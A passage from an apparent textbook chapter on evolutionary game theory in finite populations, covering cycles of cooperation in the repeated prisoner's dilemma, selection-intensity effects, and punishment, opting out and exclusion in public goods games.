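The enlarged chain is more accurate, but unlike the limit distribution $\lambda$, it requires a specific value of $\mu$, because the time spent in a mixture depends on how its lifetime compares with the wait for a mutation. The modeler also has to find the mixtures and decide which last long enough to include. Sixteen strategies form 120 pairs, and a computer can quickly solve the one-dimensional chain for each pair. Multiplying a pair's mean contest length by $\mu$ shows whether the pair needs its own state. Mixtures of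 three or more strategies take more work to find.

The transitions also become harder to calculate. Suppose the simple game has a third strategy that earns 0.4 against everyone. A single newcomer using it has an advantage over a uniform population of A or of B, whose members earn almost nothing, but a disadvantage against an even mixture, whose members earn about 0.5. The pairwise fixation probabilities don't cover the contest with the mixture. While all three strategies are present, all three counts can change, so the product formula no longer applies and one has to solve or approximate a chain with up to 5,151 states for a hundred players.

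## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: several strategies and cycles

Defection dominates in a single prisoner's dilemma, but if the same two players meet many times, each can respond to what the other did before, and cooperation can pay. Suppose that in each round two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Four strategies for this game come up again and again:

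- Always cooperate (ALLC) and always defect (ALLD) ignore the other player's moves.
- Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.
- Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS), also known as perfect tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round, repeats its move after getting 5 or 3, and switches after getting 1 or 0.

The space of all possible strategies is too large for an exhaustive analysis, which is why most studies work with a small selection, as *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) explains. Leave WSLS aside for now. Averaged over $m$ rounds, the other three earn:

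| | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALLC earns | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ALLD earns | 5 | 1 | $1+4/m$ |
| TFT earns | $3-\kappa$ | $1-1/m-\kappa$ | $3-\kappa$ |

Here $\kappa$ is a small amount subtracted from a TFT player's payoff each round, because the player has to keep track of the other player's moves. ALLD is the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only strategy against which every deviator earns strictly less. In a TFT population, a player who switches to ALLC earns just as much if $\kappa=0$ and slightly more if $\kappa>0$.

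### From defection to tit-for-tat to cooperation and back

In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) found that a finite population cycles from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. They also found that it can spend practically all of its time at TFT, even though one would expect it to settle at ALLD, the only strict equilibrium.

For example, suppose there are 100 players, ten rounds and $\kappa=0.01$, with the Fermi rule at $\beta=1$ applied to the average payoff per round. A lone TFT player among defectors earns 0.89, slightly less than they do. But TFT players earn almost 3 from each other, so they do better than defectors once there are eight of them. A single TFT player takes over with probability 4.0 per cent, four times the neutral chance. Everyone in the resulting TFT population cooperates, so an ALLC player earns slightly more than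 the others because it avoids the cost $\kappa$. It takes over with probability 1.6 per cent. Nobody in the ALLC population punishes defection, and a single defector takes over with probability 87 per cent.

Moves in the other direction are rare or practically impossible. A defector who enters a TFT population takes over less than once in $10^{32}$ attempts. The main exception is a direct return from ALLC to TFT, which succeeds in 0.6 per cent of attempts.

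In a one-way cycle the population visits each state equally often, so the time it spends there is inversely proportional to the chance that the next strategy takes over. TFT withstands about 64 ALLC mutants on average, ALLD about 25 TFT mutants and ALLC little more than one defector. The solution of the full embedded chain is close to these proportions:

| Cost of TFT over ten rounds | ALLC | ALLD | TFT |
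| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9% | 18.2% | 80.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 27.7% | 71.0% |
| 0.8 | 1.7% | 78.9% | 19.4% |

The cost matters mainly because it makes the TFT state easier to leave. TFT and ALLC would otherwise be neutral towards each other and the population would drift between them, but with the cost, selection pushes the population on towards ALLC, and from there to defection. The cost also makes it slightly harder for TFT to invade a population of defectors.

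In a strict equilibrium, a few deviators earn less than the incumbents, but strictness doesn't determine how many deviators are needed before they earn more. Among a hundred defectors, eight are enough. With more rounds, the initial loss to a defector matters less, and with more players, ALLC takes longer to spread by drift. A population of 1,000 that plays 100 rounds, with the same total cost of 0.1, spends 94 per cent of its time at TFT.

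### A rule for weak selection

Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, derived a simple condition for any number of strategies when selection is weak. With $a_{ij}$ for the payoff of strategy $i$ against strategy $j$, and mutation rare and uniform, strategy $k$ has more than its equal share $1/K$ if

$$L_k=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(a_{kk}+a_{ki}-a_{ik}-a_{ii}\big)>0.$$

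Each term compares $k$ with one rival, using the quantity $a+b-c-d$ that decided the stag hunt. A strategy can lose some of these comparisons and still do well on average. Expanding the balance condition for small $\beta$ gives the shares themselves:

$$\lambda_k\approx\frac1K\Big(1+\frac{\beta N}{2}L_k\Big).$$

The approximation needs a large population, but one in which $\beta N$ is still small.

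For ALLC, ALLD and TFT without a cost, there are three comparisons to make. ALLD beats ALLC by $1+5-0-3=3$. TFT beats ALLD by $3+(1-1/m)-(1+4/m)-1=2-5/m$. TFT and ALLC tie. Dividing the totals by three gives

$$L_{\text{ALLC}}=-1,\qquad L_{\text{ALLD}}=\frac13+\frac{5}{3m},\qquad L_{\text{TFT}}=\frac23-\frac{5}{3m}.$$

With ten rounds, ALLD and TFT both score 0.5. With twenty, TFT scores 0.58 and ALLD scores 0.42. These scores are distinct from the strategies' shares, which at $\beta N=0.1$ and twenty rounds are 34.3 per cent for TFT, 34.0 for ALLD and 31.7 for ALLC.

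Under this rule, ALLD has a positive score only because of its large win over ALLC. It loses to TFT in any game of at least three rounds. Without ALLC, TFT would be more common than ALLD in games of three or more rounds, rather than only in games of more than ten.

### When stronger selection changes the ranking

It would be convenient if the weak-selection ranking carried over to stronger selection. It doesn't, even in this game. With eight rounds, a hundred players and no cost, the shares are:

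| Selection intensity | ALLC | ALLD | TFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\beta=0.001$ | 31.7% | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.9% | 23.0% | 76.1% |
| $\beta=10$ | 0.0% | 95.3% | 4.6% |

At $\beta=0.001$, ALLD is narrowly ahead, as the rule predicts for fewer than ten rounds. At $\beta=1$, a defector almost always takes over an ALLC population, so halving ALLD's payoff advantage over ALLC would make little difference. TFT players still overcome their initial disadvantage about 3 per cent of the time, while ALLC replaces TFT by drift only 1 per cent of the time. At $\beta=10$, TFT overcomes its initial disadvantage only once in 2,100 attempts. ALLC still replaces TFT one time in a hundred, because selection intensity doesn't affect drift between strategies with equal payoffs. ALLD is therefore ahead again, this time by a wide margin.

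Bin Wu, Julian García, Christoph Hauert and Arne Traulsen showed in 2013 that such reversals are common. For a broad class of evolutionary processes, the most common of three or more strategies at one selection intensity can be the rarest at another, even if players meet only in pairs. In randomly drawn games, the chance that the ranking changes rises quickly with the number of strategies, and a change is almost certain with eight or more. I would therefore not rely much on a weak-selection ranking of many strategies unless selection in the population is weak.

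### Large populations and the cheapest tree

At a fixed selection intensity, the ranking can also depend on population size. The exponential rates that came from two triangles in the stag hunt also show which of several strategies survive as the population grows. Fudenberg and Imhof define the rate for each pair as

$$c_{ij}=-\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{\ln\rho_{ij}(N)}{N}.$$

If $c_{ij}$ is positive, $\rho_{ij}$ falls roughly like $e^{-c_{ij}N}$. The rate $c_{ij}$ is positive whenever $i$ is a strict equilibrium against $j$, and zero if the newcomers do better from the start or the two strategies always earn the same.

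In the tree formula for the long-run shares, each tree's product of fixation probabilities then behaves like $e^{-CN}$, where $C$ is the sum of the rates along the tree's arrows. As $N$ grows, the tree with the smallest $C$ outweighs the others, and the long-run share of the strategy it leads to approaches 1. If trees leading to different strategies tie for the smallest $C$, then $C$ alone does not determine those strategies' shares.

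The earlier game with three strict equilibria, in which strategy 1 prevailed among ten players and strategy 3 among fifty, shows the method at work. Under the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, the cheapest trees are:

| Strategy | Cheapest tree | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 → 3 → 1 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 3 → 1 → 2 | 0.578 |
| 3 | 1 → 3 and 2 → 3 | 0.345 |

Strategy 3 therefore wins in the limit, and the odds of finding the population at 1 rather than 3 fall like $e^{-0.095N}$.

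### Any fixed number of rounds selects defection

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with all four strategies and no cost for TFT, we only need to know which rates are zero. ALLC, TFT and WSLS always cooperate with one another, so each replaces another by drift with probability $1/N$. This probability falls more slowly than exponentially as $N$ grows, so the rate is zero. The probability that ALLD takes over ALLC does not shrink as $N$ grows, so that rate is also zero. The tree WSLS → TFT → ALLC → ALLD therefore has a total rate of zero.

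Every tree that leads to another strategy needs an arrow out of ALLD. For any finite number of rounds, that arrow has a positive cost, because each of the other strategies cooperates in the first round and loses something to a defector. So the share of time the population spends at ALLD approaches one as $N$ grows.

The cost can be tiny, though. Lower the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 4, for a reason that will become clear shortly. TFT players then overtake defectors once they make up a share $1/(2(m-1))$ of a large population, and under the Fermi rule the rate for TFT to replace ALLD is

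$$c=\frac{\beta}{4m(m-1)}.$$

With $\beta=1$, this is 1/360 for ten rounds and 1/39,600 for a hundred, so the exponential decline hardly matters until $N$ is comparable to 360 or 39,600, respectively.

### Infinitely many rounds

If the game never ends, TFT's first-round loss to ALLD does not affect its average payoff. A TFT player earns 1 per round against a defector, the same as defectors earn from each other, so ALLD is no longer a strict equilibrium. TFT players earn 3 per round from each other. The first few drift almost neutrally, and they begin to gain noticeably from meeting each other when they number around $\sqrt N$. Their chance of taking over falls only as $1/\sqrt N$, which in a large population is far above the $1/N$ chance for a neutral mutant.

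WSLS has more trouble with defectors, because it cooperates with them every second round. Let $T$ be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. A defector averages $(P+T)/2$ against WSLS, while WSLS players get $R$ from each other, so WSLS resists defectors if $2R>P+T$. With $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, both sides equal 6, which is why $T$ is lowered to 4.

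Fudenberg and Imhof proved that, when the condition holds, the population spends two thirds of its time at TFT and one third at WSLS. A TFT population drifts slowly to WSLS or to ALLC, each at the same rate. If it drifts to ALLC, defectors soon take over and TFT soon replaces them. A WSLS population also drifts to TFT or to ALLC, each at that same rate, but both routes end at TFT. The population therefore moves from WSLS to TFT at twice the rate it moves from TFT to WSLS, so it spends twice as much time at TFT.

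In terms of trees, three have the same leading size, and two of them end at TFT. The result depends on equal mutation rates. In general TFT's share is

$$\frac{m_{WC}+m_{WT}}{m_{TW}+m_{WC}+m_{WT}},$$

where $m_{WC}$ is the relative frequency of mutations from WSLS to ALLC, and so on. If $2R\le P+T$, defectors take over WSLS easily and TFT gets all the time.

### Why mid-sized populations follow the infinite case

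The last result assumes infinitely many rounds, which no real game has, but Fudenberg and Imhof proved that it also describes long finite games in populations of intermediate size. If the smallest population in a chosen range is large enough for the infinite game to be near its limiting shares, then with enough rounds the finite game's shares are also close to those limits for every population size in the range. This confirmed a conjecture that Imhof and colleagues had made for their simpler model.

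The shares under the Fermi rule at $\beta=1$, with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, show how the range depends on the number of rounds:

| Players | Rounds | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | WSLS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 4.5% | 24.7% | 48.4% | 22.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.2% | 17.0% | 54.1% | 27.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.2% | 3.4% | 64.3% | 32.2% |
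| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0% | 1.7% | 65.5% | 32.8% |

With ten rounds, a population of 100 comes closest to the two-to-one pattern, and a population of 2,000 almost always defects. With a hundred rounds, the pattern still holds in a population of 10,000, but a population of a million would spend practically all its time at ALLD.

The upper end of the range grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. The theorem that defection wins in large populations is therefore misleading for groups of a few hundred that interact dozens of times, even though it is true for their game.

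### What happens when players make mistakes

All of this assumes that players never defect by accident. Tit-for-tat became famous under that assumption when it won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised from 1978. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, studied the infinitely repeated game with a small chance of error in every move.

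After a single mistake, two TFT players take turns defecting. Another mistake can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection, and over a long game the pair averages $(R+S+T+P)/4$ instead of $R$. Two WSLS players recover quickly from a mistaken defection. The victim switches to defection and the offender keeps defecting, so both get $P$ in the next round and then switch back to cooperation. WSLS also exploits ALLC, since after an accidental defection it gets $T$ and keeps defecting, so ALLC can no longer drift into a WSLS population.

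To state the results, let cooperation cost the cooperator $c$ and give the other player $b$. In large populations with rare mutation, the winner depends on which strategies are present:

| Strategies | Winner |
| --- | --- |
| ALLD, TFT | TFT if $b>c$ |
| ALLD, TFT, ALLC | ALLD |
| ALLD, WSLS, ALLC | WSLS if $b>3c$ and selection is weak enough; ALLD if $b<3c$ |
| ALLD, WSLS, ALLC, TFT | WSLS if $b>2c$; ALLD if $b<2c$ |

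Adding ALLC undermines TFT because unconditional cooperators earn more than TFT players in a TFT population. The probability that they take over does not shrink as the population grows, and once they have taken over, defectors replace them.

Adding TFT helps WSLS, although the population spends almost no time at TFT. Without TFT, WSLS has to displace ALLD directly, which for weak selection requires WSLS to be risk-dominant ($b>3c$). With TFT, the population can leave ALLD by way of TFT, and WSLS only has to resist defectors once it is established. That requires $b>2c$, which is the condition $2R>P+T$ again.

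### Does the choice of strategies decide the result?

These reversals support an objection to the approach. If adding one strategy can change the winner, a modeller who picks the strategies by hand may also determine the result.

Imhof and colleagues tested their own conclusion by adding generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), which sometimes cooperates after the other player has defected. They computed the shares for 10,000 players and $c=1$:

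| Benefit $b$ | GTFT forgives a defection | ALLD | WSLS | GTFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | (not included) | 97.4% | 0.8% | – |
| 1.5 | 1 time in 10 | 35.9% | 0.4% | 63.3% |
| 1.5 | 1 time in 2 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 2.5 | (not included) | 3.4% | 96.5% | – |
| 2.5 | 1 time in 10 | 3.4% | 94.5% | 2.1% |
| 2.5 | 1 time in 2 | 2.1% | 95.7% | 2.2% |

At the lower benefit, the outcome depends on whether the model includes GTFT and on how generous GTFT is, but WSLS prevails in every version at the higher benefit. So, at least when GTFT is the strategy added, the objection is serious near the threshold for cooperation and much weaker well above it.

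García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, make the objection more systematically. They argue that the set of ALLC, ALLD and TFT is biased because it leaves out strategies that are just as simple. A strategy that responds only to the other player's last move consists of a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. If each of these is deterministic, there are eight such strategies. Without selection, a population with the original three would spend two thirds of its time in fully cooperative states. With all eight, it would cooperate exactly half the time, because every strategy has a mirror image with cooperation and defection exchanged.

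García and Traulsen compared the three-strategy set with the full set in an imitation process with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, varying the population size and the expected length of the game. The three-strategy set modestly overestimated cooperation, but reciprocity still led to cooperation with the full set. Under very strong selection, TFT and ALLD remained the most abundant strategies. Under weaker selection, other strategies mattered, and one that cooperates once and then always defects could be about as common as ALLD.

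They recommend checking the three-strategy model rather than discarding it. The check compares it with a set that includes every strategy of the same complexity, and lets the evolutionary process determine which ones are relevant. This takes little computation with the rare-mutation method, because eight strategies need only 56 fixation probabilities.

Which strategies make up a complete set still depends on what the modeller lets players remember. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) applies the method to two classes of strategy. If players can respond only to the other player's last move, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff only slightly, allowing random responses helps cooperation because it makes generous tit-for-tat possible. If players can also respond to their own last move, the deterministic rule WSLS does best, and random responses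 bring no further gain. With longer memories, there are soon too many strategies to include them all.

WSLS corrects mistakes when both players move at once, but not when they take turns. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* simulated games that lasted 25 rounds on average. Players who moved simultaneously cooperated more and used strategies resembling WSLS. Those who took turns cooperated less, and their cooperative strategies included ones resembling generous tit-for-tat. The same pattern appeared in games of at least ten rounds.

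## Public goods games: many players, opting out and punishment

Reciprocity works less well in groups than in pairs, because a player who stops cooperating to retaliate against one free-rider also hurts everyone else. The standard model for groups is the public goods game, in which $n$ players drawn at random from the population each decide whether to pay 1 into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor $r$, and all $n$ players share it equally, including those who paid nothing. With $n=5$ and $r=3$, contributors get back only 0.6 of their own payment, so defection dominates, even though each player would earn 2 if all contributed and nothing if all defected.

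### Payoffs in randomly drawn groups

The count $j$ of A-players still describes the population, but a player's payoff now depends on who else is in the group. Let $a_k$ be what an A-player earns when $k$ of its $n-1$ co-players use A, and $b_k$ what a B-player earns in that case. The co-players are a random draw from the other $N-1$ members of the population, so the average payoffs are

$$\pi_A(j)=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{\binom{j-1}{k}\binom{N-j}{n-1-k}}{\binom{N-1}{n-1}}\,a_k,\qquad
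\pi_B(j)=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{\binom{j}{k}\binom{N-j-1}{n-1-k}}{\binom{N-1}{n-1}}\,b_k.$$

The fractions are the probabilities of each group composition. With 20 cooperators among 100 players, for example, a defector has a 40 per cent chance of being in a group with no cooperators. For $n=2$ the formulas reduce to the payoffs for pairs.

The rest of the calculation is the same as for pairs, and Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem saves some work. With four strategies and groups of five, there are 140 combinations of a player's own strategy and those of its co-players. Only the 52 combinations with at most two strategies affect the limit distribution, because a third strategy is almost never present.

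### Which of two strategies is more common

Under the Fermi rule, we can add up the payoff differences over all mixed states, as in the stag hunt. With identities from *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, this gives

$$\frac{\rho_A}{\rho_B}=\exp\!\Big(\beta\Big[\frac Nn\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(a_k-b_k)-a_{n-1}+b_0\Big]\Big).$$

In a large population, A is therefore more common than B if

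$$a_0+a_1+\dots+a_{n-1}>b_0+b_1+\dots+b_{n-1}.$$

Every composition of the co-players has equal weight because every mixed state of the population does. If the share of A-players is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the number of A-players among $n-1$ co-players is uniformly distributed from 0 to $n-1$. For two players, the condition is risk dominance. *Strategy abundance in evolutionary many-player games with multiple strategies* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2011) recovers the three-player version as a special case of a weak-selection formula for any number of strategies. The condition holds at every $\beta$ under the Fermi rule, but may hold only under weak selection for other rules.

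In the game with $n=5$ and $r=3$ the payoffs are:

| Contributors among the four co-players | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperator earns | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Defector earns | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.0 |

Defectors win by 6 to 4. For an exact result with 100 players, we need the difference between the average payoffs:

$$\pi_C(j)-\pi_D(j)=\frac rn\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}-1\approx-0.42.$$

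A cooperator's payoff minus a defector's is the same in every mixed state, slightly below −0.4 because players don't meet themselves. Over the 99 mixed states, these differences add up to −42. At $\beta=0.1$, the ratio of a cooperator's fixation probability to a defector's is $e^{-4.2}$, or 0.015, so the population spends 1.5 per cent of its time cooperating and 98.5 per cent defecting. A lone cooperator takes over once in about 1,600 attempts, and a lone defector once in 24.

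Cooperation would be the more common strategy only if $r$ exceeded $n(N-1)/(N-n)$, which is 5.21 here. But then players would get back more than they contributed, so there would be no dilemma.

Real returns are rarely a fixed multiple of what people contribute. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* lets $r$ depend in any way on the number of contributors in the group, and finds that only the return in a group where everyone contributes affects which strategy is more common. The other returns cancel when the summed payoffs of cooperators and defectors are compared. For example, a cooperator with two contributing co-players and a defector with three are both in groups with three contributors, so they receive the same share of the pool. The share from a group where everyone contributes does not cancel, because no defector can receive it.

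So the threshold of 5.21 applies only to the return when the whole group contributes. Suppose the multiplier is 6 when all five players contribute and 1.1 otherwise. At $\beta=0.1$ the population spends 82 per cent of its time cooperating, even though cooperators do worse than defectors until about 63 per cent of the population cooperates.

### Why punishers fail when everyone has to play

In many experiments, people pay to punish those who contribute nothing. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, asked how this behaviour could spread by imitation. They added punishers to the game above, with the same $n$, $r$ and $N$. A punisher contributes, then fines each defector in the group 1 and loses 0.3 itself per fine. Cooperators contribute but do not punish.

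With these three strategies and rare mutation, the population defects nearly 100 per cent of the time. A lone punisher among defectors pays 1.2 to fine four people and also loses by contributing. Punishers earn less than defectors until there are 32 punishers.

Defectors who enter a population of punishers face a higher barrier than that initial one, so the initial barrier isn't the whole explanation. With only these two strategies, punishers would be more common than defectors at any $\beta$ under the Fermi rule, because the payoff differences add up to 98 in their favour. But when nobody defects, punishers and cooperators earn the same, so cooperators can replace punishers by drift. Defectors then take over, much as they do after ALLC replaces tit-for-tat in the repeated game.

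As in the repeated game, stronger selection makes the initial barrier harder to overcome without slowing the drift. Under the Fermi rule the shares in this compulsory game are:

| Selection intensity | Cooperators | Defectors | Punishers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\beta=0.001$ | 32.9% | 32.7% | 34.4% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 5% | 72% | 23% |

The top row follows from the weak-selection formulas in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*. With a fixed return of 3, the population consists of punishers more than a third of the time whenever the fine exceeds the cost of imposing it by more than 0.21. Punishers can also succeed with small fines if all-punisher groups have a high enough return. These are current conditions for punishment to be favoured, but the bottom row is a reason not to apply them when players respond strongly to payoffs.

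### What changes when players can stay out

Hauert and colleagues then added a fourth strategy, staying out of the joint project. Non-participants earn 1 regardless of what others do, which is more than the 0 that defectors get from each other but less than the 2 that contributors get. If only one member of a group wants to take part, there is no game and that player also earns 1.

James Fowler proposed in 2005 that optional participation could let punishment emerge. In his model, a cooperator could play the game alone, and punishers could recognise non-punishers even when there was nobody to punish. Hauert and colleagues removed both assumptions. The corrected model gives no clear result for an infinite population, so they turned to finite ones.

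They used the Moran process with $\beta=0.249$. The important fixation probabilities are:

| Population | Newcomer | Chance of taking over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperators | Defector | 0.08 |
| Defectors | Non-participant | 0.25 |
| Non-participants | Cooperator | 0.07 |
| Non-participants | Punisher | 0.07 |
| Cooperators | Punisher | 0.01 |
| Punishers | Cooperator | 0.01 |

Solving the embedded chain gives the long-run shares, here for the original model and three variations:

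| Game | Cooperators | Defectors | Non-participants | Punishers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optional | 14% | 5% | 9% | 72% |
| Compulsory | 0% | 100% | – | 0% |
| Optional, no punishers | 39% | 13% | 48% | – |
| Optional, punishers also fine non-participants | 24% | 8% | 28% | 40% |

Punishers still can't invade a population of defectors, but non-participants can replace the defectors first, since staying out earns more than joining a project to which nobody contributes. A punisher who arrives after that has no defectors to punish, so it loses nothing by being a punisher. A lone punisher earns the same as everybody else, and once there are two or more, they sometimes meet in a group and earn 2 each. Cooperators can enter in the same way, so the population is equally likely to move to punishers or to cooperators.

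The population leaves the cooperator state more easily than the punisher state. A single defector takes over a population of cooperators about one time in twelve, whereas only a cooperator can take over a population of punishers, and it does so by drift, one time in a hundred. Because the flows between states balance, the population spends about $1+0.04N$ times as long with punishers as with cooperators. This ratio is 5 for a hundred players, in line with the table, and 41 for a thousand, when the punishers' share rises to about 93 per cent.

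Fining non-participants as well makes the punishers' state harder to invade, but it also lowers the payoff of a punisher who appears among non-participants and has to fine them. Its chance of taking over the population falls from 0.07 to 0.005, and the punishers' long-run share falls from 72 to 40 per cent. Fining cooperators for failing to punish makes almost no difference, because this failure shows only when there is a defector to punish, and cooperators, defectors and punishers are rarely present together when mutation is rare.

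Players who harm others can also lead a population out of defection. Requejo, Camacho and colleagues (2012), in *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents*, replaced non-participants with "jokers", who earn nothing and inflict a damage $d$ that the other group members share. Jokers take over from defectors, who get nothing from each other and suffer the damage. A lone cooperator among jokers still gains if $r>1+(n-1)d$, so cooperators take over next, and then defectors. If players copy whoever earns more, the population spends a third of its time in each of the three states. The cycle therefore needs a strategy that beats defectors and loses to cooperators, but that strategy can be harmful. The model has no punishers, so it doesn't show whether jokers would help punishment emerge.

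### Private punishers against a paid enforcer

The weak point of the optional game is drift from punishers to cooperators, who behave identically while everyone contributes. A punishment fund can fix this. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares two kinds of punishers. Peer-punishers fine defectors after the game, as above. Pool-punishers pay a fixed fee into a fund before the game, whether or not anyone defects, much like paying for a police force. The fund then fines defectors in proportion to the number of pool-punishers in the group.

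They let each contribution benefit only the other members of the group, which sharpens the dilemma slightly. They also took the limit of strong imitation, in which players always copy someone who earns more, never copy someone who earns less, and copy with probability 1/2 when payoffs are equal. In this limit, a single defector always takes over a population of cooperators, and a single non-participant always takes over a population of defectors. A single contributor takes over a population of non-participants with probability 1/2. It has no partner and earns the same as the others, so the next change is equally likely to remove it or to produce a second contributor. Once there are two, contributors earn more than non-participants and take over.

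With peer-punishers in the optional game, the shares of cooperators, defectors, non-participants and punishers are

$$\frac{1}{N+8}\,(2,\;2,\;2,\;N+2).$$

The punishers' share increases with $N$ because drift out of their state takes longer. Pool-punishers do far worse if the fund fines only defectors. Cooperators in a population of pool-punishers save the fee from the start, so they take over every time instead of once in $N$ attempts. The result changes completely if the fund also fines people who contribute to the project but not to the fund, which is called second-order punishment. For a hundred players:

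| Punishers in the model | Second-order punishment | Cooperators | Defectors | Non-participants | Peer-punishers | Pool-punishers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 25% | 25% | 50% | – | – |
| Peer | with or without | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 94.4% | – |
| Pool | without | 28.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% | – | 14.3% |
| Pool | with | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 100% |
| Both | without | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 94.7% | 0.3% |
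| Both | with | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Second-order punishment helps pool-punishers but not peer-punishers because people who don't pay the fee can be identified even when everyone contributes to the project. The 100 per cent figure comes from the strong-imitation limit. With finite $\beta$, the population would occasionally leave the pool-punisher state.

This stability comes with a lower payoff. In Sigmund and colleagues' simulations, the fee is 0.7, so a population of pool-punishers earns 1.3 per head. Peer-punishers with nobody to punish earn 2, and non-participants earn 1. With second-order punishment, imitation still leads from peer-punishment to pool-punishment, even though the payoff falls. In the compulsory game, both kinds of punishers fail and defectors take over.

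People in the laboratory seem to make a similar choice. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), most subjects chose the fund over punishing others themselves when the fund also fined second-order free-riders, although they had to pay for it even when nobody defected.

These results depend on players being able to stay out of the game. Hauert and colleagues point out that nobody can opt out of the climate, and their model predicts widespread defection in such cases. Exclusion is another way to get cooperation started. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2017), in *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations*, studied players who pay to keep defectors from sharing in the pool. With $n=5$ and $r=3$, a lone excluder among four defectors keeps the whole return of 3 on its own contribution, a net gain of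 2, so it does better than the defectors if excluding each of them costs less than 0.5. It then has an advantage from the start and does not need non-participants to displace the defectors first. In a compulsory game with a hundred players, strong imitation and no second-order exclusion, excluders of this kind have a share of 98 per cent when they compete with cooperators, defectors and a paid exclusion fund. This depends on being able to keep people out, which is impossible for a good like the climate.

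### If anyone can punish anyone

All the models so far allow only contributors to punish. In experiments, some people also punish those who contribute more than they do, and Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, asked what happens when the model allows it. Each of their strategies specifies whether to cooperate, defect or stay out, and separately whether to punish cooperators, defectors and non-participants. That makes $3\times2^3=24$ strategies. They computed the rare-mutation shares for 100,000 randomly drawn sets of parameters and compared the averages with those for smaller sets of strategies:

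| Strategies allowed | Average cooperation | Cooperation without selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No punishment | 34% | 33% |
| Only cooperators punish, and only defectors | 87% | 50% |
| All 24 strategies | 34% | 33% |

The last column is the proportion of strategies in each set that cooperate. Part of the apparent benefit of punishment therefore comes from adding a second cooperative strategy to a list of three. The rest disappears because punishment can protect any behaviour. Non-participants who punish cooperators stop them from invading, which blocks the route by which punishment emerged in the model of Hauert and colleagues. Defectors who punish non-participants block the previous step on that route, in which non-participants invade defectors. With all 24 strategies, cooperation stayed below one half in more than 98 per cent of the parameter sets.

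In the exceptional parameter sets where cooperation exceeded 65 per cent, being punished reduced a player's payoff by 0.11 on average, compared with 7.45 across all parameter sets. When punishment is severe, players can protect any behaviour by punishing those who act differently, and most of the remaining change is drift between strategies that punish and strategies that do not. Cooperation is most common when punishment is weak and the return on contributions is high.

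The outcome depends heavily on whether people who stay out of a project would punish those who take part. Julián García and Arne Traulsen showed in 2012 that selection favours cooperation again if defectors can punish cooperators but non-participants cannot. Non-participants then cannot stop contributors from spreading, so the population can escape from defection as before.

Rand and Nowak offer some experimental evidence for their side. They recruited people online to play an optional game and then a compulsory one with punishment. Those who had stayed out of the first game punished high contributors more in the second. But by then the experiment had made them join the group. The model requires people to pay to punish contributors to a project they are free to ignore, and the experiment doesn't show that they would. Rand and Nowak call the evidence preliminary and say that other explanations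 are possible.

Later models make cooperation more likely but still allow antisocial punishment. Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, modelled the punishment fund as itself a public resource, and punishment of defectors evolved without a separate mechanism that favours cooperation. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, allowed every possible strategy in their public goods game with punishment. Players can come to coordinate their punishment of defectors, but antisocial and opportunistic strategies limit how long this coordination lasts.

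## Games between two roles: one population for each side

The players in the games so far are interchangeable. Other games have two distinct roles, such as buyer and seller or host and parasite, which differ in their available actions or in their payoffs from the same outcome. Players also learn from others in their own role; a buyer, for example, deals with sellers but copies other buyers. The natural model therefore gives each role its own finite population.

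In *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, Carl Veller and Laura Hayward showed that Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem also holds when each role has its own population. A homogeneous state is then a profile with one strategy for each population, so a game with two populations and four strategies in each has 16 homogeneous states.

### One side moves at a time

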